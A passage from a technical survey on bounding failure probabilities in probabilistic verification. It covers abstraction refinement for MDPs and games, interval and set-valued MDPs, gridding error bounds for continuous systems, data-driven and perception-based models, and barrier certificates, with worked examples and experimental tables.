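Gracia and Lahijanian prove that this ordering is general. For the same partitions of the states and the disturbance, every distribution that a set-valued MDP allows is also allowed by a multi-interval MDP, whatever its clusters. The set-valued MDP puts all of a cell's probability in a cluster if the cell is certain to lead there, and none if the cell can't reach it, so the cluster's total probability lies within the multi-interval limits. The adversary in the set-valued MDP therefore has no extra options, and the guaranteed upper bound on failure probability is at least as tight. The result also covers IMDPs, which are multi-interval MDPs whose clusters are single regions.

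The set-valued update searches for the worst region in each cluster and doesn't need a linear program. The model needs only the probability of each cell and a list of the regions it can reach, not limits for individual transitions. These lists can become long, because the same region may appear in the clusters of many cells. Gracia and Lahijanian find that the updates take the least computation relative to those of an IMDP when the state has few dimensions and the disturbance partition is coarse. A finer disturbance partition tends to tighten the bounds but adds clusters to search.

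Set-valued MDPs still lose some joint information. In the real system, one exact starting point determines where every disturbance leads. But in the abstraction, the adversary can choose the worst region for the first cell as if the system had started at one edge of its starting region, and the worst region for the fifth cell as if it had started at the opposite edge. The adversary can also put a cell's entire probability on a region that only a small part of the cell leads to.

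## Refinement and what it costs to tighten a bound

If a bound is too loose to settle a question, the analyst can split some of the merged states and compute it again. Kattenbelt and colleagues automate this with a loop:

1. Start from a coarse partition. Theirs has three groups: the initial states, the target states and everything else.
2. Build the game for this partition and compute lower and upper bounds.
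3. Stop if the gap is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, split some of the groups and go back to step 2.

What to split depends on player A, who picks a concrete state from each group and so makes the choices that merging created. The strategy-based rule compares one best strategy for the lower bound with one for the upper bound. Where player A's picks differ between the two, it splits the group into three parts: states that behave like the first pick, states that behave like the second, and the rest. The value-based rule considers all of player A's best picks and splits a group into up to four parts, depending on whether a state attains the lower bound, the upper bound, both or neither.

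If the two bounds differ, player A's picks for them must differ in at least one group, and that group can be split. Fixing player A's picks turns the game into an ordinary MDP in which only player C has choices. If player A made the same picks for both bounds, player C would face the same MDP each time, and the bounds would be equal.

For the merged drone, player A picks normal flight for the lower bounds and the fault for the upper bounds. The first split separates normal flight from the fault and gives exact answers, but it restores the full four-state model.

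Kattenbelt and colleagues illustrate the rules with a model of five states, *s*₀ to *s*₄, and ask for the maximum expected number of steps to reach *s*₄. The loop starts with *s*₀ to *s*₃ in one group. The lower bound for this group is 2, and the upper bound is infinite because player A can keep some runs from ever reaching *s*₄, and such runs count as infinitely long. Player A picks *s*₃ for the lower bound and one of the other three states for the upper bound, so both rules split off *s*₃. After the split, the lower bounds rise to 4 for the remaining group and 3 for *s*₃, but both upper bounds are still infinite.

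In the next round, player A picks *s*₂ for the lower bound and either *s*₀ or *s*₁ for the upper bound. The strategy-based rule uses only one of those two, so it separates all the states and ends up with the full model. The value-based rule keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁ together because both attain the upper bound.

### When the loop ends

Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that a finer partition never loosens any of the four game bounds, provided the target states keep their own group. The proof translates strategies between the finer and coarser games, much as the soundness proof translates them between the game and the concrete model.

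Both rules split at least one group in every round, so the loop must end if the model is finite. In the worst case, it ends with every state in its own group, and the gap is then zero. For an infinite model, the proof of termination requires a finite quotient under probabilistic bisimulation, meaning that the states fall into finitely many classes whose members behave alike and can be merged without loss. Neither rule separates members of the same class, so there can be only finitely many splits.

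Even when the refinement loop is certain to end, the upper bound can stay vacuous until the last round. Suppose a mission has 1,000 stages. In each stage the system fails with probability 10⁻⁶ and otherwise moves to the next, and after the last stage it is permanently safe. The true failure probability is about 0.001.

If all the stages are merged into one group, "in progress", player A can always pick a stage other than the last, so the mission never finishes and the upper bound is 1. For the lower bound, player A picks the last stage. The first split therefore separates only that stage, the second separates stage 999, and so on. The upper bound is still 1 after 998 rounds, and the 999th brings it down to 0.001.

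If any two stages share a group, player A can jump back from the later one to the earlier one forever, so every partition except the full model gives a bound of 1, whatever splitting rule is used. The analyst can get a tighter bound by computing the probability of failure within 1,000 steps, since the mission takes at most that long. Every stage has the same risk, so the single merged group then gives the exact answer.

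### What the 2010 experiments measured

Kattenbelt and colleagues ran the loop on standard models until the relative gap at the initial state was below 10⁻⁴. These are some of the results for the value-based rule, with the time that the model checker PRISM needed to solve the full model:

| Model | Quantity | Full model (states) | Abstraction (states) | Rounds | Loop (seconds) | PRISM (seconds) |
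|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf, 8 devices, 128 addresses | Minimum probability of success | 2,092,513 | 855 | 128 | 3,300 | 270 |
| CSMA/CD network protocol | Minimum probability that a retry counter reaches 7 | 2,221,189 | 3,176 | 267 | 3,580 | 134 |
| FireWire leader election | Maximum expected time | 84,152 | 5,572 | 2,379 | 7,681 | 25 |
| Randomised consensus, 5 processes | Maximum expected time | 1,257,216 | 4,144 | 1,027 | 34,133 | 14,956 |

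The abstraction is about 2,400 times smaller than the full model for Zeroconf, but only 15 times smaller for FireWire. For two of the Zeroconf models and a FireWire model, the loop found smaller abstractions than people had built by hand. The value-based rule usually gave the smaller abstraction but was sometimes slower. On the FireWire model in the table, the strategy-based rule needed only 203 rounds and 833 seconds.

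These results show how far the models can be compressed. They don't show that the method can handle models too large for PRISM, because the prototype had to build the full model in PRISM before merging its states. For Zeroconf, constructing the abstractions took 3,287 of the 3,300 seconds, and a tool that avoided this step could be much faster than PRISM. The consensus model leaves less room for improvement, because solving the games alone took 12,278 seconds.

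For Zeroconf, the tolerance applies to the probability of success, so it is loose for the much smaller probability of failure. If the true failure probability is 12.8 per million, as in one of the 2006 models, the tolerance would allow an upper bound of about 113 per million. An analyst who cares about failure should therefore apply the tolerance to the failure probability.

The solver also used the unsound relative stopping rule, with a threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the reported upper bounds could be too low.

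Braitling and colleagues found that refinement made analysis feasible for some of the models whose probability is practically 1. They stopped the direct solution of a file-system model with 28,736 states after five hours, whereas refinement took 23 minutes. When they added a hardware disaster to a version with 7,176 states, the probability was 0.95, and refinement took about 37 minutes compared with 28.5 for the direct solution.

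### Refining only until a limit is settled

When a regulator sets a fixed limit on failure probability, the refinement loop can stop as soon as the limit no longer lies between the lower and upper bounds, even if the gap between them is still large. This can save many rounds if the true probability is far from the limit.

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) also works towards a fixed limit. The method comes from non-probabilistic verification, where a single failing run is enough to show that a system is unsafe. If the abstraction contains such a run, the tool checks whether the concrete system allows it and, if not, refines the abstraction to exclude the run.

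*Probabilistic CEGAR* (Hermanns, Wachter and Zhang, 2008) adapted the method to probabilistic models, where a counterexample is a set of runs. It uses predicate abstraction, which groups states that agree on a list of true-or-false statements, such as "the drone has a fault". When a counterexample turns out to be spurious, a technique from logic called interpolation generates new statements that help to exclude it.

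Suppose the limit for the merged drone is 0.2. One run of the abstraction goes straight from "in the air" to "crashed" with probability 0.5. The concrete drone can't crash in its first step, so this run is spurious. Adding the statement about the fault excludes it and lowers the upper bound to 0.1, which meets the limit. If the limit were 0.05, the run from normal flight to a fault to a crash would be a genuine counterexample, because its probability is 0.1.

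Such sets can be very large even for small models. The earlier example of a slow-changing system has only three states and fails with probability 0.5, but no single failing run has a probability above 10⁻⁷. A counterexample to a limit of 0.4 therefore needs about eight million runs.

Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, use small MDPs as counterexamples. They show that sets of runs, tree-shaped models and Markov chains can't express every violation of the wider class of safety properties they consider. Finding the smallest counterexample is NP-complete, but finding a minimal one, from which nothing more can be removed, takes only polynomial time. The method then checks whether the concrete model can reproduce the counterexample in the same way as the abstraction does. The paper gives algorithms for each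 step but, as Kattenbelt and colleagues point out, no implementation.

Predicate abstraction doesn't require the full model. *PASS*, by Hahn, Hermanns and colleagues, presents a tool that uses logic solvers to compute finite abstractions of programs with infinitely many states. Storm also avoids building the full model, but it uses games. It extracts the game from the model's description, so its refinement loop can analyse models that are too large to build, which the 2010 prototype could not do. According to Hensel and colleagues, however, the extraction is often the most computationally demanding part of the procedure.

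### Widening in programs with loops

An abstraction can also describe a group by the range of a program variable. If a loop keeps increasing a counter, the analysis produces the ranges 0, 0 to 1, 0 to 2 and so on, possibly without end. Widening replaces the growing range with a much larger one, such as 0 to infinity, so that the construction finishes. The bounds remain sound because the larger range includes all the smaller ones, but the analysis loses some information about the counter.

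*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) describes a program that tries to receive 100 packets. At each attempt, the connection breaks with probability 0.01. If it breaks after at least one packet has arrived, the program ends normally. If it breaks before any packet has arrived, the environment decides whether the program fails or starts again.

| Failure probability | True value | Widening at once | Widening after the second pass |
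|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.01 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.01 |

If the analysis widens immediately, it merges "no packets yet" with "some packets" and removes the limit of 100. The abstract program can then keep receiving packets until the connection breaks, and fail as if none had arrived. Delaying the widening keeps the case of no packets separate, and the upper bound on the maximum failure probability falls from 1 to the exact value.

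Delaying every widening makes the abstraction larger, so it matters where the delays occur. Esparza and Gaiser rank the candidate groups by their gap multiplied by the probability of the path leading to them. On one test program, this ranking needed 23 rounds, while a rule that delays all widenings up to a certain depth needed 81. On the largest Zeroconf model, the ranking was slower, taking up to 51 seconds compared with 8. A mixture of the two rules came close to the better rule in both cases.

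The way the abstraction describes its groups can matter more than which groups the tool refines. In the same test program, a variable starts at 0 or 1 with equal probability and then moves up or down in steps of 5. The maximum probability that it ends at 1 is 0.5, because a variable that starts at 0 can never reach 1. An abstraction that records ranges doesn't capture this, but one that records remainders gives the exact answer in one round and 0.4 seconds. After ten minutes, PASS had only narrowed the maximum to between 0.5 and 0.7. On Zeroconf, however, PASS took about a second and was faster than the range abstraction. Esparza and Gaiser stress that examples favouring either approach are easy to find.

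*Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (2025) separates a program's probabilities from its meaning. The initial abstraction is an MDP built from the program's structure, and its maximum probability of reaching a violation is an upper bound on the program's failure probability. Refinement then deals only with what the statements do, so existing tools for non-probabilistic programs can do it unmodified. For the packet program, a structure that ignores the counter would give an upper bound of 1. A conventional tool can prove that no run fails after receiving a packet, and excluding such failures reduces the bound to 0.01.

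Other work looks for better ways to choose and divide groups. Braitling and colleagues observe that the three-way split can leave states in the remainder that behave almost like player A's picks and cause the same disagreement in the next round. They therefore consider the distance between distributions when dividing a group. They also start with low numerical precision and increase it as the abstraction improves. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) considers the probability of one event given another. A common rule is to first refine states that runs visit often and from which they are likely to reach the target, but these figures aren't available for every state in a conditional question. The paper instead refines the candidate farthest from the initial state, a simple rule chosen after preliminary experiments.

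### When a finer abstraction gives a worse bound

The theorem that refinement never loosens a bound applies to games built from nested partitions. Refining other kinds of abstraction can loosen the bound. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) gives an example with two timers. Timer *x* expires at a random time between 3 and 4, and timer *y* at a random time between 0 and 4. The probability that *x* expires first is 1/8.

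The abstraction records only the interval in which each timer expires, and an adversary decides which timer expires first when the intervals overlap or touch. If the abstraction divides *y*'s range into 0–2 and 2–4, only the second interval overlaps *x*'s, and the upper bound is 1/2. If it uses 0–1, 1–3 and 3–4, the last two intervals both overlap or touch *x*'s, and the bound rises to 3/4. The new partition has more intervals but doesn't refine the old one, because it drops the boundary at 2. Keeping that boundary and adding ones at 1 and 3 would leave the bound at 1/2.

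The paper suggests that never removing a boundary might keep the bounds from getting worse. Its method, which chooses intervals by their probability, doesn't guarantee this. The paper also conjectures that the error tends to zero as the intervals shrink.

With interval MDPs, even a properly nested split can make the bound worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone approaches its destination in a north or south wind and can land on one of two pads:

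| | Over forest | Over lake | Pad 1 | Pad 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North wind | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| South wind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The drone later crashes with probability 0.9 if it is over the forest and 0.8 if it is over the lake. Landing on a pad is safe. The true maximum crash probability is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

If the abstraction merges the two winds, and also merges forest and lake into "off course", the probability of going off course is exactly 0.5 and the upper bound is 0.45. Splitting "off course" back into forest and lake gives each of them, like each pad, a probability between 0 and 0.5. These intervals no longer require the drone to go off course exactly half the time, so the adversary can put 0.5 on the forest, 0.5 on the lake and nothing on the pads. The bound then rises to 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85.

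Splitting the winds as well would restore the exact answer. Keeping the old limit on the combined probability of forest and lake takes less computation and holds the bound at 0.45. The multi-interval MDPs of Gracia and Lahijanian can represent this limit as a cluster. Set-valued MDPs avoid the problem if the lists of reachable regions are exact. After a split, each disturbance cell keeps its probability and can lead only to parts of the regions it could reach before. The worst of these parts is no worse than the worst of the old regions, so the upper bound can't rise.

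A refinement method must also track which probability each stored value represents. *Symbolic Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers models where time can pass before the next action. If no action is possible yet in a state, the probability of reaching the target without a delay is 0, but waiting may make an action possible. The method therefore distinguishes the probability without a delay from the highest probability over all permitted delays. If the target is a failure, using the first as an upper bound on the second could certify a dangerous state as perfectly safe.

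## How loose the bounds become for continuous and large models

Refining an abstraction of a finite model can at worst reproduce the whole model, but with a continuous model the analyst has to stop at some finite grid and accept the slack that remains in the bound. Many published experiments report a certified bound next to simulated runs of the same system, which gives a rough idea of how large this slack is.

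### Dividing a continuous space into cells

Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013), in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures for the Abstraction and Verification*, describe a common way to estimate the probability that a system stays in a bounded safe set for *N* steps:

1. Divide the safe set into cells.
2. Pick one representative point in each cell.
3. From each of these points, calculate the probability of moving into every other cell in one step.
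4. Add one more state for everything outside the safe set. A run that enters it never leaves.

The result is an ordinary Markov chain. Its failure probability is only an estimate, because real runs don't pass through the representative points. The estimate differs from the true value by at most

error = *N* × *h* × *V* × *δ*.

*V* is the volume of the safe set, and *δ* is the diameter of the largest cell. The constant *h* limits how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state, so for two current states in the same cell, the densities at any next state differ by at most *hδ*. Integrating this difference over the safe set gives an error of at most *hVδ* per step, or *NhVδ* over *N* steps. Adding this total to the estimated failure probability gives a sound upper bound.

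Suppose a drone must keep each position coordinate between −1 and 1 for ten steps. In every step, an independent Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 0.5 moves each coordinate. With one coordinate, *h* is about 0.97 and the error is 19.4*δ*, so an error of 0.01 requires about 3,900 cells. With three coordinates, the error is 49*δ*, so an error of 0.01 requires about 17,000 cells along each axis, or 5 × 10¹² in total.

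Weaker disturbances increase the guaranteed error on the same grid, even though a drone that drifts less is safer. The error grows because weaker disturbances concentrate the next state in a narrow peak that shifts with the current state. Halving the standard deviation multiplies *h* by 4 in one dimension and by 16 in three.

The error formula can easily give a number above 1, which is vacuous as a bound on the error in a probability. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate study the probability that three quantities in a model of gene regulation all stay within 10 per cent of their usual values for ten steps. On a deliberately coarse grid of 64 cells, the simplest formula gives an error of 7,095, and the sharpest gives 13.5 after almost 18 hours of computation. An adaptive grid with 15,236 cells reduces the error to 7.68, or to 1.94 with a better formula. For some starting points, the probability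 computed from the Markov chain is little more than 0.001, but nothing guarantees that this is even roughly right. If the error keeps shrinking in proportion to the cell width, reducing it from 1.94 to 0.01 would take about 10¹¹ cells.

The adaptive grid uses a separate *h* for each pair of cells and repeatedly splits the cell with the largest error. The tool presented in *FAUST²* (Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani, Gevaerts and Abate, 2014) automates this procedure. If a controller can choose from a continuous range of inputs, the tool also divides that range into cells, which adds a second term to the error.

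Interval and set-valued MDPs need no separate error term because they treat the differences within a cell as choices for the adversary. Gracia and Lahijanian build both kinds from reachable sets, which contain every state the system can reach in one step from a given state cell, under a given action and any disturbance in a given disturbance cell.

A Gaussian disturbance has no largest value, so one disturbance cell has to cover everything beyond some cut-off. A disturbance in this cell could send the system almost anywhere, and the adversary will choose failure. If two independent disturbances are each cut off at four standard deviations, this cell adds at most 0.00013 to the computed failure probability in each step, or 0.12 over 1,000 steps. A more distant cut-off reduces this addition but makes the other disturbance cells larger, unless the analyst adds more of them.

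### Growth with dimension

With 30 cells along each axis, a grid has 27,000 cells in three dimensions and about 6 × 10¹⁴ in ten. The transitions need even more room, because a full table of intervals has an entry for every pair of cells. The table below assumes two 8-byte numbers per pair and a single action:

| Dimensions | Cells | Full table of intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 13 megabytes |
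| 3 | 27,000 | 12 gigabytes |
| 4 | 810,000 | 10 terabytes |
| 6 | 729 million | 9 million terabytes |
| 10 | 5.9 × 10¹⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ terabytes |

In practice, a program can save space by leaving out transitions that can't occur. One of Gracia and Lahijanian's interval models, with 27,000 cells and ten actions, takes up 0.6 gigabytes instead of about 117. But the number of cells still grows exponentially with the dimension.

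High-dimensional systems are usually given a coarser grid. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) analyses a seven-dimensional system with 2,097,152 cells, only eight per axis. Even at that resolution, a full table of transition-probability intervals would take 70.4 terabytes.

### Certified and simulated failure rates

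Gracia and Lahijanian tested four kinds of abstraction on the same grids. Two of their test systems are wheeled vehicles that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe area. For each abstraction, they computed a controller and bounds on its probability of success. They then picked 100 starting regions at random and simulated 1,000 runs from each.

They report success probabilities. Subtracting these from 1 gives the following failure probabilities for the three-dimensional vehicle, averaged over the starting regions. The grid has 27,000 cells throughout, and only the division of the disturbance changes:

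| Disturbance cells | Abstraction | Certified upper bound | Simulated failure | Computing time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | IMDP | 0.952 | 0.134 | 7 |
| 37 | Set-valued MDP | 0.589 | 0.087 | 12 |
| 65 | IMDP | 0.757 | 0.126 | 9 |
| 65 | Set-valued MDP | 0.395 | 0.090 | 17 |
| 101 | IMDP | 0.521 | 0.120 | 13 |
| 101 | Set-valued MDP | 0.293 | 0.091 | 28 |

The best bound is about three times the simulated rate, and the worst is seven times. Multi-interval MDPs were not a practical compromise. On the coarsest division they certified 0.782 after almost six hours, and on the other two they reached the six-hour limit.

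"Failure" here includes never reaching the goal, so a bound of 0.952 may reflect an adversary that only keeps the vehicle away from the goal, rather than one that could crash it on 95 per cent of its runs. The rows also describe different controllers. The controller from the set-valued MDP fails less often in simulation, so the tighter abstraction seems to have produced a better controller as well as a better bound. In a few cases a provably tighter abstraction has a slightly worse average, apparently because the starting regions vary between methods, so small differences between rows mean little.

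Much of the slack comes from the disturbance grid. With 37 cells, each bounded cell is 1.3 standard deviations wide, so the adversary can choose from a wide range of disturbances within it. With 101 cells, the width falls to 0.8 standard deviations. Refining the grid adds no states to the model, but the set-valued MDP has to store more clusters, and its memory use doubles to about one gigabyte.

For the two-dimensional vehicle, Gracia and Lahijanian refined the state grid instead. Going from 900 to 5,625 cells lowered the certified failure probability from 0.355 to 0.043 with the IMDP, and from 0.077 to 0.016 with the set-valued MDP. The simulated failure rate on the finest grid was about 0.001. But between 2,025 and 3,600 cells, the IMDP's average gap stayed at 0.064 while the time to compute the controller and bounds rose from two minutes to eight.

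The third test system is a building with heated rooms and a fixed controller. It fails only if the temperatures leave the safe range within 15 steps. All simulated success rates round to 1.000, so fewer than 1 run in 2,000 failed.

| Rooms | Cells | Certified failure, IMDP | Certified failure, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 0.072 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 0.143 | 0.025 |

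The grid has 12 cells per axis in every row, yet the IMDP's bound is five times as high for four rooms as for two. One reason is that the states reachable under one disturbance cell overlap more grid cells in higher dimensions. If this reachable set crosses one cell boundary along each axis, it touches 4 cells in two dimensions and 16 in four. It isn't wholly inside any of them, so it adds nothing to their lower limits in the IMDP. The set-valued MDP still requires the disturbance cell's full probability to be distributed among the 16 cells.

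For four rooms, the set-valued MDP took about seven minutes and the IMDP took two. The set-valued MDP's bound of 0.025 is the tightest in this comparison for a four-dimensional system, but it is still at least 50 times the simulated failure rate. The vehicle's bound of 0.293 is much closer, in relative terms, to the true failure probability.

### Whether a finer grid removes the slack

More computation does not guarantee that bounds from IMDPs built from reachable sets will approach the true probability. In the earlier example, each of five disturbance ranges leads to one of two neighbouring regions. With the first three of the six regions as failures, the one-step bound was 1 for the IMDP and 0.6 for the set-valued MDP.

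If both grids are refined to 101 ranges and 102 regions, and regions 1 to 51 are the failures, then the first 50 ranges always lead to failure, the 51st may, and the rest never do. The true probability is therefore between 50/101 and 51/101, or about 0.5. The set-valued MDP's bound is 51/101. The IMDP allows a probability of up to 1/101 for region 1 and up to 2/101 for each of the next 50, which adds up to 1. Its bound is therefore still vacuous, and refining both grids further in the same way would not lower it.

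*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) gives a general condition under which refinement works. An abstraction can allow more than one distribution for the same state and action, and the distance between two of them is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If the largest such distance shrinks to zero as the cells shrink, the bounds converge to the true probability.

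In the example, the IMDP can place nearly all the probability in the first half of the regions or in the second half. These two distributions stay about half the width of the whole range apart, however small the cells are. The set-valued MDP can move each range's probability only from one region to its neighbour, so its largest distance shrinks to zero as the cells shrink. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that set-valued MDPs meet the condition in general, and that their refinement algorithm then reaches any desired gap in finite time. The proof assumes a fully known model, a bounded disturbance and a limited number of steps.

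Some IMDPs converge too. For simpler systems, such as linear ones with Gaussian disturbances, a program can directly compute the lowest and highest probabilities of moving between two cells instead of counting reachable sets. The gap between these two probabilities narrows as the cells shrink.

Convergence can still be too slow for small probabilities. For a two-dimensional car-parking problem over 100 steps, Mathiesen and colleagues report an average gap of 0.020 with 2,500 cells and 0.0014 with 360,000. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the cell width. If this trend continued, a gap of 10⁻⁶ would require about 7 × 10¹¹ cells, even in two dimensions.

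### Using independence between dimensions

In many systems, the disturbance affects each dimension independently, and Mathiesen and colleagues use this property to reach seven dimensions. Their decoupled IMDPs store separate intervals for each axis instead of one interval for each destination cell. With eight cells per axis in seven dimensions, each starting cell needs about 56 intervals instead of two million. The whole model fits into 2.3 gigabytes.

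Keeping separate intervals for independent movements also makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a drone moves left or right and, independently, up or down. The probability of moving right lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does the probability of moving up. The drone fails if it moves right and up or left and down. An ordinary IMDP multiplies the limits and gives each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. The two safe combinations can then have a probability of 0.16 each, so the bound on failure is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. Because the movements are independent, the actual worst case is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

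Finding that exact worst case is hard in general, so the algorithm solves a simpler problem. It handles one dimension at a time and lets the adversary pick the distribution for the second after seeing the outcome of the first. In the example, the adversary favours "up" after a move to the right and "down" after a move to the left, which gives 0.6. The bound is still sound and never looser than the ordinary IMDP's, but it keeps some of the slack that the exact worst case would remove.

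The results below are averages over all starting cells, and most of the experiments cover ten steps. The last column includes both building the abstraction and computing the bounds, on 12 processor cores:

| System | Dimensions | Cells | Certified failure | Gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that must reach a goal | 2 | 1,600 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 22 seconds |
| Car with learned dynamics | 3 | 25,600 | 0.638 | 0.346 | 33 seconds |
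| Building automation | 4 | 1,225 | 0.737 | 0.734 | 0.3 seconds |
| Cart-pole with neural-network dynamics | 4 | 192,000 | 0.996 | 0.763 | 13 minutes |
| Linear system | 6 | 262,144 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 6 minutes |
| Linear system | 7 | 2,097,152 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 3.9 hours |

The number of dimensions alone evidently doesn't determine how loose a bound is. The two largest systems have some of the best bounds, but they have linear dynamics and no control inputs. The building's grid is very coarse and its analysis takes a fraction of a second, so there is plenty of room to refine the grid. Mathiesen and colleagues show that the building's gap shrinks with more cells. An ordinary IMDP method on the same grid certified only 0.910.

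A bound of 0.048 over ten steps is also less useful for a system that runs continuously. It amounts to about 0.005 per step, which would compound to 0.99 after 1,000 steps if the rate stayed the same.

A method that gives tighter bounds for the same number of cells can still need more memory to reach a given gap. In the car-parking problem, Mathiesen and colleagues compare their decoupled IMDP with SySCoRe, a tool that builds an ordinary MDP. With 2,500 cells, the gap is 0.265 for SySCoRe and 0.020 for the decoupled IMDP. But SySCoRe stores far less per cell, and with 360,000 cells it reaches a gap of 0.006 in 115 megabytes, while the decoupled IMDP needs 938 megabytes for a gap of 0.007. SySCoRe can build such grids only in two dimensions, so the comparison doesn't extend to larger systems.

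### Learned dynamics

The cart-pole in the table is a cart that has to keep a pole balanced, with its motion modeled by a neural network. Its average upper bound on failure probability, 0.996, is close to vacuous. Part of this may be real risk, because the average includes starting cells from which the pole is already falling, and the lower bound on failure is about 0.23. The bound also varies widely between cells, and in at least one the certified probability of success is above 0.4.

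The decoupled method was still a large practical improvement over an earlier IMDP method. It built the abstraction in four minutes, while the earlier method took almost 12 hours and had an average certified success of 0.000.

The dynamics of the three-dimensional car come from Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that fits a function to data and estimates the uncertainty of the fit. The certified upper bound on the car's failure probability is 0.638 and the lower bound is about 0.29, so the gap accounts for between a half and two-thirds of the upper bound. Failure here includes not reaching the goal in time.

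### Why intervals from data are wider

Without a model of the dynamics, the analyst can estimate the transition probabilities from recorded moves, but every interval must then be wide enough to allow for sampling error. If the system never left the safe set in 10,000 recorded moves from one cell, the probability of leaving from that cell is at most 0.0003 per step, with 95 per cent confidence.

But the certificate depends on all the intervals being correct, and with 27,000 cells and ten actions there are about 7.3 billion of them. The simplest way to get 95 per cent confidence overall is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error equally among them. This makes each interval much wider and raises the upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set to 0.0026 per step. The bound on failure probability over 100 steps is then 0.23, even if the real system never fails. Lowering the per-step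 limit to 10⁻⁶ would take about 26 million recorded moves for every cell and action.

The bounds also loosen because each recorded move starts from one point, while the intervals have to hold for every point in the cell. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) handles this by assuming a known limit on how far apart two moves can end if they start close together and meet the same disturbance. Each recorded endpoint then becomes a small region that covers the possible endpoints from the whole cell. If the region straddles several grid cells, the move can't count as certain evidence for any one of them. An overly cautious limit makes these regions larger and the bounds looser. If the limit is too small, the intervals may be wrong.

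Nazeri and colleagues also assume that the disturbance acts independently on each dimension, which lets them estimate the axes separately. In the example, each cell and action then needs 90 intervals instead of 27,000. Sharing the permitted error among fewer intervals lowers the limit only from 0.0026 to 0.0020, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of intervals. Having more data for each interval helps more. If 10,000 moves spread evenly over 27,000 cells, most cells get one or none, while the 30 divisions of a single axis get about 333 each.

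The method was tested on five systems with up to four dimensions, including a pendulum, a wheeled vehicle and a planar robot. With the same data and overall confidence, it certified a probability of success up to 25 percentage points higher than an ordinary IMDP did, and its model needed up to 23 times less memory.

Sparse data can also produce transition probability intervals that start at zero, which let the adversary remove a transition. Bahmani and colleagues explain that this can happen when both the dynamics and the disturbance are unknown. An existing method avoids the problem when the dynamics are linear and known and only the disturbance is unknown.

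### Controllers that rely on learned perception

A controller that uses a camera acts on an estimate of the system's state, usually from a neural network, so the model has to track both the true state and the estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models pairs of true and estimated states and uses confidence intervals for the transition probabilities, so the result is an IMDP. If the true and estimated states use the same grid, pairing them squares the number of states, so a grid of 900 cells becomes a model with 810,000 states.

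Perception errors also depend on conditions such as the light. Suppose a landing system misjudges its height in 1 per cent of steps by day and 20 per cent at dusk. An abstraction that covers both has to allow for a 20 per cent error rate at every step, so its upper bound on the probability of at least one error in ten steps is 0.89. The true probability by day is 0.10. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) criticises earlier work for using a single abstraction of perception in all conditions, which made the results too imprecise. It builds a separate abstraction for each condition, so the analyst has to know which conditions can occur and have data from each.

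Another approach is to model the images themselves. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) computes how each pixel can change as objects in the scene move, then uses this to compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The paper applies the method to three standard simulated control tasks, including the cart-pole. The method does not compute probabilities, but Gracia and Lahijanian's abstractions need reachable sets of this kind as input. The abstractions remain sound if the sets are too large, but each unnecessary state gives the adversary another option, which can loosen the bound.

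## Upper bounds obtained without partitioning the states

An analyst can avoid building a grid by finding a single formula that bounds the failure probability from every state at once.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate, also called a supermartingale certificate, is a function *B* that assigns a number to every state. It has to meet three conditions:

1. *B* is never negative.
2. *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
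3. From any safe state, the expected value of *B* after one step is at most *c* above its current value, for some constant *c* ≥ 0.

The probability of failure within *T* steps is then at most

*B*(start) + *cT*.

To prove this, let every run stop when it fails and keep its last value of *B* from then on. The expected value of *B* rises by at most *c* per step, so after *T* steps it is at most *B*(start) + *cT*. Failed runs have a value of at least 1 and all other runs have a value of at least 0, so the expected value is at least the probability of having failed.

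If *c* is 0, the bound is *B*(start) for any length of time, and the conditions match those of the fixed-point certificates for finite models. If an adversary makes choices in the model, the third condition has to hold for every choice.

Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan derive this bound in *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) as a special case of a result by Kushner on stochastic stability. In the general version, the limit on the expected value of *B* at the next step also depends on its current value, which can tighten the bound.

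### How the choice of function changes the bound

One example is a one-dimensional system that moves at each step from *x* to *x′* = 0.5*x* + *w*, where *w* is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.01. It starts at 0 and fails if |*x*| reaches 1 within ten steps.

The simplest barrier is *B* = *x*². Its expected value after one step is 0.25*x*² + 0.01, which is at most 0.01 above *x*². With *c* = 0.01 and *B*(start) = 0, the bound is 0.1. Santoyo and colleagues' general version also uses the factor 0.25, but this lowers the bound only to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 0.096.

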